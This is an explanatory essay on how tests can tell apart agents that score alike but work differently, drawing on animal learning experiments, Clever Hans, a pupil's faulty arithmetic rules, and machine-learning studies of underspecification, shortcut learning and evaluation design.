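An animal that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or from a habit that no longer depends on wanting it. A hungry animal gets fed either way. If the food loses its value, an animal that presses to get the food should press less, while one that presses from habit should carry on. Psychologists use this difference to tell the two apart in what they call an outcome devaluation test.

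*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on mice whose heads were held still so that researchers could later record from the same brain cells for days. Pressing one lever produced a tone and a drop of chocolate or vanilla drink, and pressing a second lever did nothing. In the last stage of training, a press earned a drink only after an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds. One group of mice spent two days on this stage and the other spent seven. Both groups learned to prefer the first lever.

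Before the test, each mouse could drink as much as it wanted for 45 minutes. On one day it got the flavour it had been earning, and on another day it got the other flavour as a control, because a mouse might press less after any large drink. The researchers then counted lever presses for ten minutes without giving rewards, so the mice couldn't learn anything new from the drink during the test.

The mice with two days of training pressed significantly less just after having their fill of the flavour they had previously earned. Those with seven days of training showed no significant difference (p = 0.63). That doesn't prove the second group ignored the devaluation completely, but its effect differed between the groups (p < 0.0001) in the 27 mice tested.

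A second test reversed the effect of pressing. A drink now arrived every 20 seconds if the mouse did nothing, and each press reset the timer. A mouse that never pressed would have received 180 drinks in the hour. The mice with more training pressed more and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without rewards.

Manusky and colleagues then repeated the tests on 39 mice, some of which had a modified virus in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that overlaps with the one Packard and McGaugh silenced in rats. The virus made the cells there sensitive to a drug that reduces their activity. Under the drug, mice with this virus and seven days of training became sensitive to devaluation again (p = 0.015), and pressed less when pressing delayed the drink. Control mice received the same training and drug but had a virus without this effect. They continued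 to respond from habit, so the drug alone doesn't explain the change.

A devaluation test can go wrong if the food hasn't lost its value. An animal that still wants the food will keep pressing for it and will look like an animal acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this happened in experiments on people.

Those experiments followed one by Tricomi and colleagues, in which people pressed keys to earn snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while people with one day of training pressed less. Three later studies failed to find this effect of training. In two of them, most people hardly changed their responses even after the shorter training, and the researchers suggested that one day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán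 and colleagues thought these people might still have wanted the snacks, because they didn't have to eat what they earned and could save it for later.

To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. They had 107 students press keys to earn pictures of diamonds or gold bars, both worth money. One group trained for one day and the other for three. The experimenters then told each student that one of the two pictures would now lose them money, and asked how pleasant each picture was. In the test that followed, the students pressed much less for the devalued picture than for the other one, and the amount of training had no significant effect on this difference.

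A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who changed their behaviour a lot and 36 who changed it less. If training creates habits, a smaller share of the group with more training should have changed a lot. Instead the share was larger, at 40 out of 52, compared with 31 out of 55 in the group with one day of training. Students who rated the devalued picture as more pleasant also tended to change less. The correlation between the effectiveness of devaluation, measured by these ratings, and the change in behaviour was 0.32, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from the two earlier studies.

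These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably doesn't explain all the differences between people. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they found two groups where they had predicted one. Still, researchers can't class a person who keeps pressing as acting from habit until they have checked that this person no longer wants the reward. An average drop in pleasantness ratings isn't enough, because the ratings could have dropped for only some of the people.

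The same question applies to the mice, some of which may still have wanted the drink during the main test. Manusky and colleagues did check that mice can tell the two flavours apart and prefer the other one after drinking their fill of one, but they used eight other mice and gave them 90 minutes to drink, twice as long as in the main test. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both training groups drank similar amounts beforehand, and the test in which pressing delayed the drink gave the same pattern without any devaluation. A mouse could fail that second test because it was slow to learn the new arrangement, but the two tests have different weaknesses, so they make a stronger case together than either would alone.

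### A horse that watched the questioner

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to count, read, add and say what day of the week a date fell on. His owner, Mr von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans usually answered by tapping a hoof. A group of investigators that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf reported finding no tricks and no unintentional signals of any known kind. Von Osten seems to have believed in the horse's abilities.

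In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he tested the horse by changing what the questioner knew. To test reading, he held up cards with numbers that only Hans could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with trials in which the questioner knew the answer. Tiredness or a bad mood would have affected both kinds of trial equally.

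| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. In 35 trials where Hans certainly couldn't see the questioner, he got two answers right, or 6 percent. In 56 trials where he could see the questioner, he got 89 percent right. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain his failures.

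This test could easily have misled people. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72 percent of those 39. If Pfungst had counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, as von Osten did, the horse would have appeared to get about half of his answers right without seeing him.

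Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst could make Hans fail by suppressing the movements and could control the tapping by making them deliberately. These results are stronger evidence than the movements alone, because a questioner might have moved in response to the horse.

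Hans resembles the broken thermometer whose hidden helper kept the room at the temperature it showed, except that Hans's helpers didn't know they were helping. He could detect movements that most onlookers missed, and people mistook this ability for arithmetic.

Pfungst concluded that Hans couldn't read or count. The rats are a reason to be a little more careful, because an animal may know something that doesn't guide its behaviour when another cue is available. A horse that could count but preferred to follow the questioner's head movements would also fail when the questioner didn't know when to move. But Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner too, and there was no other evidence that he could count. Pfungst's conclusion about Hans is very probably right, though the experiments don't show what a horse could learn from different training.

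### A good pupil with the wrong rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a series of conversations with Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. His class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which pupils worked alone through worksheets and tests. Pupils could move on if they scored at least 80 percent on a test, and Benny had progressed further than most of his class.

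When Benny multiplied decimals, he ignored the decimal points and multiplied the digits as whole numbers. He then counted the decimal places in the numbers he had started with and gave the answer the same total. For 8 × 0.4, he worked out that 8 × 4 = 32 and put in one decimal place, which gave 3.2. This is a correct way to multiply decimals. Benny also used it for addition and subtraction:

| Problem | Benny's method | Benny's answer | Right answer |
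|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 0.4 | 8 × 4 = 32, one place | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, three places | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 3 + 4 = 7, two places | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 4 + 1.6 | 4 + 16 = 20, one place | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 748 − 7 = 741, two places | 7.41 | 0.48 |

Counting the places works for multiplication because tenths multiplied by tenths give hundredths. Tenths added to tenths are still tenths, so Benny's rule gives a wrong answer whenever he adds two positive numbers and at least one has a decimal place. The rule still works for adding whole numbers, so it would give the right answer to every question on a test of decimal multiplication and whole-number addition, however long the test was.

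Benny had another rule for turning fractions into decimals. He added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 5/10 became 1.5. He also got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with that. The rule is occasionally right by accident, as with 9/6, where 9 + 6 = 15 gives the correct answer of 1.5.

Many of the answers Benny's rules produced were wrong, so the rules don't fully explain how he passed. The worksheets helped, because they often began with a model answer. Erlwanger watched Benny trace over one and then quickly fill in the rest of the set, apparently looking for a pattern. When he scored below 80 percent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. An aide marked the work against a key and returned it directly to him, so his teacher didn't see his mistakes unless he brought them to her.

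The key also gave Benny a reason to keep his rules when he was marked wrong. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, and that the aide would mark one of them wrong if the key had the other. He concluded that his other wrong answers were also right answers in a different form. He thought, for example, that 2 + 0.8 could be 1.0 as a decimal and 2 8/10 as a fraction. He described looking for the answers in the key as "a wild goose chase".

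Part of the problem was that the programme's record of a pass at 80 percent didn't show which questions a pupil had missed or how many attempts it had taken. Anyone who read Benny's original answers would have seen some of his errors. Others would have stayed hidden, because nobody could tell from a correct 3.2 what he would do with 0.3 + 0.4. To find those, Erlwanger had to ask new questions and have Benny explain his answers.

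Benny's rules were hard to change. Erlwanger saw him twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny could now write 29/10 as 2.9, but he still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. Measuring things seemed to make him question his rules more. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and a friend was 145.5, and he knew that together they came to 303.0 centimetres. His rule gave 30.30, but he trusted the first total more, even though nobody had told him he was wrong.

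The case is a standard reference in mathematics education. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, examined 311 references to it in 253 publications and found that 79 of them used it to support the claim that correct answers don't imply understanding. One pupil is enough to support that claim, but his case doesn't show how many other pupils who passed were like him, which a teacher would need to know to judge how strongly a pass indicates understanding.

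### Experts and new problems

Benny's rules were wrong for some ordinary school problems, but even an agent whose procedure is right for all of them can fail when something changes. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, and can change them or invent new ones.

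Two cooks might make equally good bread from the same recipe every day, though one knows only the steps and the other also knows what the yeast is for and how warmth affects it. If the kitchen turns cold, the first cook may bake the dough after the usual hour and get a heavy loaf, while the second will probably let it rise longer. Routine expertise is still real competence, and in a kitchen that never changes, the second cook's extra knowledge may make no difference to the bread.

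A new problem doesn't always separate the two kinds of expert, because it may be too hard for both. Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin addressed this in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (2004), a study of how ninth-grade pupils learn statistics. They gave some pupils a chance to learn during the test.

One of the topics was how to compare scores from different sets of data. Suppose Ann gets 80 in a biology exam and Ben gets 76 in a music exam, and the average mark in both is 70. Ann is 10 points above the average and Ben is 6. If marks typically differ from the average by 10 points in biology but only 4 in music, Ann is 10/10 = 1 typical difference above the average and Ben is 6/4 = 1.5, so Ben did better relative to his class than Ann did relative to hers.

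Some pupils had to invent their own way of making such comparisons, and they generally didn't arrive at the standard method. Others were shown a method and practised it. Everyone later took a test that included a difficult problem of this kind. Half the pupils in each group were given a worked example earlier in the test, from which they could learn how to solve the problem.

Among pupils who didn't get the worked example, the two groups did equally well on the difficult problem. Among those who did, the pupils who had tried to invent a method did better. A teacher who gave the test without the example would have concluded that the two kinds of lesson had worked equally well. Schwartz and Martin found similar results in a second study, in which the pupils' regular teachers gave the lessons.

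The argument depends on the pupils without the worked example, because if the inventing group had already known how to solve the problem, they should have done better without the example too. Their advantage was in learning from the example, much as one of Evans's two speakers could learn ten new sentences from a lesson that taught the other only one. The results don't show exactly why. The inventing group may have understood better what a good method had to do, or they may have paid more attention to the example because they had struggled with a similar problem. Researchers could separate these explanations by making sure both groups study the example equally carefully.

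## Trained models that score alike and generalise differently

Researchers can train copies of a neural network that differ only by chance. A network's weights are partly random before training, so researchers can repeat the training with the same program and examples, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples. If the copies score alike on an ordinary test but differently on a changed one, the cause can't be the program's design or the choice of examples, because the copies share both.

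An ordinary test evaluates a model under normal conditions, because its new examples come from the same source as the training examples, while a changed test evaluates the model under novel conditions.

### A hundred copies of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT had already learned from a large amount of text, and fine-tuning trained it further on a new task. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small added part that gives the final answer.

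The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On 9,815 ordinary examples, every copy got between 83.6 and 84.8 percent right. Two copies gave the same answer 93 percent of the time on average, and all 100 got the same 526 examples wrong.

One shortcut for this task is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts like this one. Guessing would get half of these right:

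| Test | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Same words, and the shortcut is right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Same words, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Same words, with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Same words, first sentence passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Even the best copies failed on passive sentences, so none had mastered the grammar. The copies differed widely in only one of the six main sentence categories. In two others, nearly all of them did badly, with averages of 5 and 13 percent. Copies can therefore agree because they all rely on the same shortcut.

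Training can be pictured as moving downhill through a landscape, where each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the model's error on the training examples. Training continues until it reaches a valley. If few training examples distinguish matching words from using grammar, a valley where the model matches words can be about as deep as one where it uses grammar. The random starting weights and order of the examples then determine which valley the model reaches.

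McCoy and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, and later work supports it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study in which Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well on these sentences lay in a different valley from those that failed.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test examples.

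Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1), and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5). Both pairs fit the early case counts, but in the model about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5 percent with the second.

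D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program started. More counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, just as you can't determine a thermometer's sensitivity by taking more readings at 20 degrees. Epidemiologists get around this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and changed only the random seed, a number that determines all the random choices in training. They also made 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

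| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Very bright | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A typical good copy got 22 percent of the pixelated photographs right and a typical bad one 17 percent, a much smaller difference than between the copies of BERT. But a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

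A model's confidence can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the actual diagnoses about equally well on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type could not have chosen between them using results from the first four.

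Training many copies and keeping the one with the best ordinary score also helps little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT. The top 15 percent of copies on one ordinary test set did only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another, so most of their advantage on the first was luck. Copies of the larger version differed more consistently from one another, so a high score would be a better reason to prefer one of them.

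### Shortcuts that every copy takes

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut raises the ordinary score. In those cases, training favours the shortcut, and comparing copies of the model may not expose it because they all use it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built such a case from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version, they put a faint watermark on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs. In a second, they watermarked half of each, and in a third, none. A rule that labelled watermarked photographs "dog" and the rest "cat" would be right 80 percent of the time on the first version and 50 percent on the other two.

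They trained classifiers on each version and tested them on all three. The scores show how often a classifier gave a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat:

| Trained on | Watermark mostly on dogs | Watermark on half of each | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| Watermark on half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| No watermark | 85% | 87% | 90% |

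The classifiers in the first row scored best on their own ordinary test and worst on the other two. Someone who chose a classifier by its score on the first version would therefore have picked one that relied on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues also tried five popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output. The methods highlighted the watermark strongly in every case, even for classifiers that had never seen one in training. The highlighting was almost the same whether or not a classifier had learned to use the watermark.

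Real datasets can contain unintended shortcuts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a widely used dataset of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. Simple programs that weight each word can identify the fakes with about 99 percent accuracy. But the real articles all came from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged, so a program can do well by recognising the publisher's style.

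Verma first removed the obvious clues. The agency's name appeared in 99 percent of the real articles. Real and fake articles never shared a subject label, so the label always gave away the answer. About 19 percent of the test articles also appeared in the training data. Removing all of this lowered the score by only about one percentage point. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, the score was still about 0.93 out of 1. The remaining clues were publishing habits, such as weekday names in agency reports and picture credits on websites.

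Verma then changed the test in two ways. In one, the programs trained on earlier articles and judged later ones. In the other, they trained mostly on politics and judged articles with different subject labels, such as world news. Verma also tested DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Both programs caught at least 95 percent of the fakes in every test, but they differed in how many real articles they wrongly called fake:

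| Test | Word-weighting program | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Later period | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| New subjects | 5% | 77% |

Testing on articles from the later period did not reveal the problem, probably because the publishers had kept their styles. A tester who considered newer articles a demanding test would have been wrongly reassured. Testing on new subjects did reveal the problem, and DistilBERT's performance fell more, although it had the better ordinary score. DistilBERT had also scored almost perfectly on practice tests on the training subjects, so those tests gave no warning. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and all five copies did badly on the new subjects.

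Some of DistilBERT's errors came from its threshold for calling an article fake. It still gave a randomly chosen fake article a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one about 97 percent of the time, so a better threshold would have prevented many of the errors. But finding one would require labelled articles on the new subjects. When Verma tested the programs on short political statements from another collection, they ranked only 54 to 57 percent of pairs correctly, which is close to chance. These statements averaged 18 words, compared with about 400 in the training articles, so the difference in length may explain some of the failure.

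Another language model probably relied on article length to detect fake news. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained it on Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model did well on an ordinary test. A second collection had equal numbers of real and fake articles, both about 165 words long, and the model called 99.7 percent of all the articles fake.

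### When the ordinary score is a good guide

Despite these failures, ordinary accuracy can help predict accuracy under novel conditions. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on ordinary tests and on changed ones, which included newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object and wildlife pictures from cameras in other places. On many of the changed tests, a model's ordinary accuracy closely predicted its score. The relationship was much weaker for some artificially damaged images and for tissue samples from a different hospital.

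The two image classifiers in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment fit the general pattern. BiT was about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, and it was also better on all four changed tests, including by 26 points on objects in unusual settings. Among copies of the same classifier, however, ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the changed tests, because the copies' ordinary scores were almost identical. The difference in ordinary accuracy between ResNet-50 and BiT was about a hundred times the typical difference between copies. Ordinary accuracy can therefore help a buyer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not between two that score 75.8 and 75.9 percent.

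Damien Teney and colleagues later found that this pattern can also reverse. On some real datasets, including the tissue samples, models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes did worse on the changed test. They argued that earlier studies had missed this by comparing too narrow a selection of models. The reversal can happen because a model that makes better use of a shortcut scores higher while the shortcut works and lower when it stops working, as the watermark classifiers and DistilBERT show.

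The correlation is therefore most useful when the features that help under normal conditions also help under the new ones, and when the models differ clearly in ordinary accuracy. Even then, its main use to a buyer is in predicting which model will do better. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76 to 26 percent on objects in unusual settings. Nobody could have worked out the size of that fall from its ordinary score alone, though a buyer could estimate it if someone had already tested similar models under the new conditions.

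### Correct definitions and correct orbits

Another way to change a test is to keep the inputs ordinary but ask the agent to use what it seems to know for a different task. Nearly everyone who can define a haiku can also recognise one, so a teacher who hears a student give a good definition can reasonably assume the student can do both. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and good questions catch those. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would and still pass the same exam.

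Researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. About 94 percent of the definitions were correct. When the models had to judge whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. They failed about 40 percent of the time when writing or editing an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but then supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, it correctly answered that it didn't rhyme.

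These figures describe seven models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether an online post shows a particular psychological bias, might be hard for people too. Still, the results show that a correct definition from these models was weaker evidence of understanding than a teacher would expect it to be from a pupil.

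Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a similar gap in physics. They trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but Newton later found a law that explained them and applied to much else. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law.

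By that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

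The comparison was somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's own mass, m₁, has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have worked it out from the positions, while the comparison model was given m₁. That could explain why the network got the planet's mass wrong, but probably not why distance dropped out of some of the formulas.

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer example in the board game Othello. Networks they trained on game records learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. When the researchers then trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same next moves as the real boards. Predicting legal moves doesn't require tracking every piece, so the original training did little to make the networks do so. Despite their accuracy on legal moves, they were poorly prepared for other questions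 about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

### Right every time

Current models are still inconsistent on some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which might change the names or the layout but require the same skill.

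Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on single tries but averaged 86 percent on whole families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, got 91 percent on single tries and 63 percent on whole families.

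Any model that sometimes makes mistakes will score lower when it needs 16 right answers in a row. If it had a 97 percent chance of being right each time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right 61 percent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent right on single tries and 92.4 percent on families. If it always failed the same 2.2 percent of questions, we would expect a family score of about 0.978⁴, or 91.5 percent.

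Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. A tester who has seen a model answer a question correctly can find the occasional errors by asking it again, but can find the consistent ones only by asking a different question.

When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four and got the other three right on all six tries, so the failure didn't mean that it lacked the skill altogether. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the researchers had checked it and found nothing wrong. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed what had changed, an error that wouldn't have appeared if it had been asked only the original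 riddle.

The models ranked in almost the same order on the stricter score as on the ordinary one. A buyer who only wanted to find the best model could therefore have used the ordinary score, but one who needed a model to be right every time would have learned much more from the stricter score.

Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores would probably be higher on ordinary easy questions. Four people answered the original question in each family and got 91 percent right, which is less than the best models managed on single tries. These people did not answer the variants or repeat any question, so the study doesn't show whether people would beat 86 percent on the stricter score.

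## Evidence that can tell the agents apart

A test can distinguish between explanations of an agent's behavior only if they predict different answers, so the tester needs to identify the explanations before choosing the test. Otherwise the result may fit all of them. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes how this happened in research on whether animals understand what others see and know.

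In an experiment that Daniel Povinelli and colleagues published in 1990, a chimpanzee watched someone put food in one of four cups but could not see which one. One person, the Knower, was in the room while this happened, and another, the Guesser, came in afterwards. Each then pointed at a cup, and the chimpanzee chose one to search. Two chimpanzees learned to choose the Knower's cup more often than the Guesser's. They might have understood that the Knower had seen the food go in, or they might have learned to follow whoever had been in the room.

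The experimenters had thought of this simpler rule, so they ran a second test in which both people stayed in the room and the Guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees again chose the Knower's cup more often. But a later analysis found that they had done no better than chance in the first five trials. An animal that understood seeing should have done well from the start. The two chimpanzees had probably learned a new rule during the test, such as following the person without a bag.

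The bag test, like the maze and devaluation experiments, used only the animals' behaviour. Behaviour can therefore tell agents apart, though checking for correct answers under normal conditions does not. Even a test that tells them apart rules out only the accounts that predicted a different result, so a severe test of a narrow claim may not test a broader one at all.

Heyes thinks researchers on animal minds take seriously any rival rule that someone can put into words, even if nobody has evidence that animals follow it. They also overlook mechanisms of memory and attention that psychologists have demonstrated but that common sense wouldn't suggest. Choosing rivals from known mechanisms makes the list manageable and gives the tester a reason from outside the record for leaving other rivals out, though the list may still be incomplete.

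### How many changes a test needs

Suppose a program has to calculate the area of a rectangle from its width, x, and its height, y. If every rectangle it has been given so far was a square, a program that multiplies x by y and one that squares y would have given the same correct answers. Doubling both sides would not show a tester whether the program uses both inputs, because the rectangle would still be a square and both programs would multiply their answers by four.

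In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) work out which changes are enough to tell apart a whole family of agents. With two inputs, x and y, the family consists of the agents whose answer is κ·xᵃ·yᵇ, where κ is a fixed positive number. The exponents a and b measure how strongly the answer depends on each input, and an agent ignores any input whose exponent is zero. The correct program has (a, b) = (1, 1), and the one that squares the height has (0, 2).

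| Change to the inputs | Answer is multiplied by | For (1, 1) | For (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double both | 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ | 4 | 4 |
| Multiply both by 10 | 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ | 100 | 100 |
| Double y only | 2ᵇ | 2 | 4 |

A tester who doubles both inputs learns that a + b = 2, which is also true of (3, −1) and infinitely many other pairs. Multiplying both by 10 gives the same equation. Doubling y alone gives b, and the tester can then subtract b from 2 to find a.

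The general result follows in the same way. Taking logarithms turns each change to the inputs into one linear equation for the exponents. With n inputs there are n unknown exponents, so the tester needs n independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that certifying that an agent uses all n inputs takes at least n changes, and that any n independent changes are enough. This is a rank condition, because the rank of a set of equations is the number of independent equations it contains. A larger change of the same kind cannot replace an independent change. A tester who only wants to know whether the agent uses y can stop after doubling y.

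All this assumes that the agent belongs to the family, and many simple agents don't. Thermometer B, which reads 10 + 0.5T at temperature T, is one of them. When the temperature doubles from 10 to 20 degrees, its reading goes from 15 to 20, a factor of 1.33. When the temperature doubles from 20 to 40, its reading goes from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.5. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that only agents in the family give the same factor from every starting point. Repeating a change from several starting points can therefore show that an agent is outside the family, but no finite number of repetitions can show that it is inside.

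### The score of an agent that ignores the input

A score also means little until we know what an agent could get without using the relevant input. Khanbayov and colleagues call such an agent "blind" and calculate the best score it could get.

One test shows a model a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and asks what distance each mark on the ruler stands for. The ruler shows its true scale in a third of the questions, half that scale in another third, and double in the rest. A model that ignores the ruler can't tell which version it has, so its best strategy is to give the same one of the three right answers every time, which scores one third. In general, the best score a model can get while ignoring the evidence being tested is the share of questions in the most common condition. This holds only if the right answers are far enough apart that no single answer counts as correct in two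 conditions, and if nothing else in the question gives away the condition.

Testers more often measure a blind baseline by hiding the input from a model and retesting it. This shows how well that one model guesses, whereas a calculated baseline covers every possible blind agent and requires no testing.

Khanbayov and colleagues tested three models on questions about 27 video clips. An agent that couldn't see the clips could have got a third of the questions right. Two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B, got none of 243 right, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 1 of 240.

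The models' wrong answers help explain these scores. The marks were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or about 1.59 millimetres, so the right answers at the three scales were about 0.79, 1.59 and 3.18 millimetres. Qwen3-VL answered 1 millimetre every time, and Gemini did so 236 times. Qwen2.5-VL answered 0.5 or 1 in all but two cases. The models were giving round numbers that happened to match none of the three scales. When the researchers told each model to ignore the video and always report the true scale, it scored exactly one third, so a ranking by score would have favoured the models told to ignore the video.

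The models may have looked at the ruler and misread it, since a model that saw a still picture of it also answered 1 millimetre. The experiment used a single laboratory set-up, and newer models might do better. Only Qwen2.5-VL was tested on all three kinds of change that the rank condition requires for this task, and it was outside the family. Its reported droplet speed should have halved when the scale halved and doubled when the scale doubled, but on average it fell by about 20 percent both times, which no single exponent can produce.

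### What the agent does along the way

Agents can reach the same result in different ways. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as an extra measure taken from the agent's actions along the way. The measure must give different values for agents that differ in the property of interest, even if their success scores are equal.

Cherep and colleagues describe two customer-service agents who both leave customers satisfied. One asks questions and works out a solution, and the other immediately offers a full refund. A tester could give them simulated complaints of varying difficulty and count the turns in each conversation. The count should rise with difficulty for the first agent and stay flat for the second. Cherep and colleagues also cite a real case from robotics, in which Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to running its motors at full power or not at all. It scored as well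 as conventional controllers on standard simulated tasks, though such jerky control could damage a real machine.

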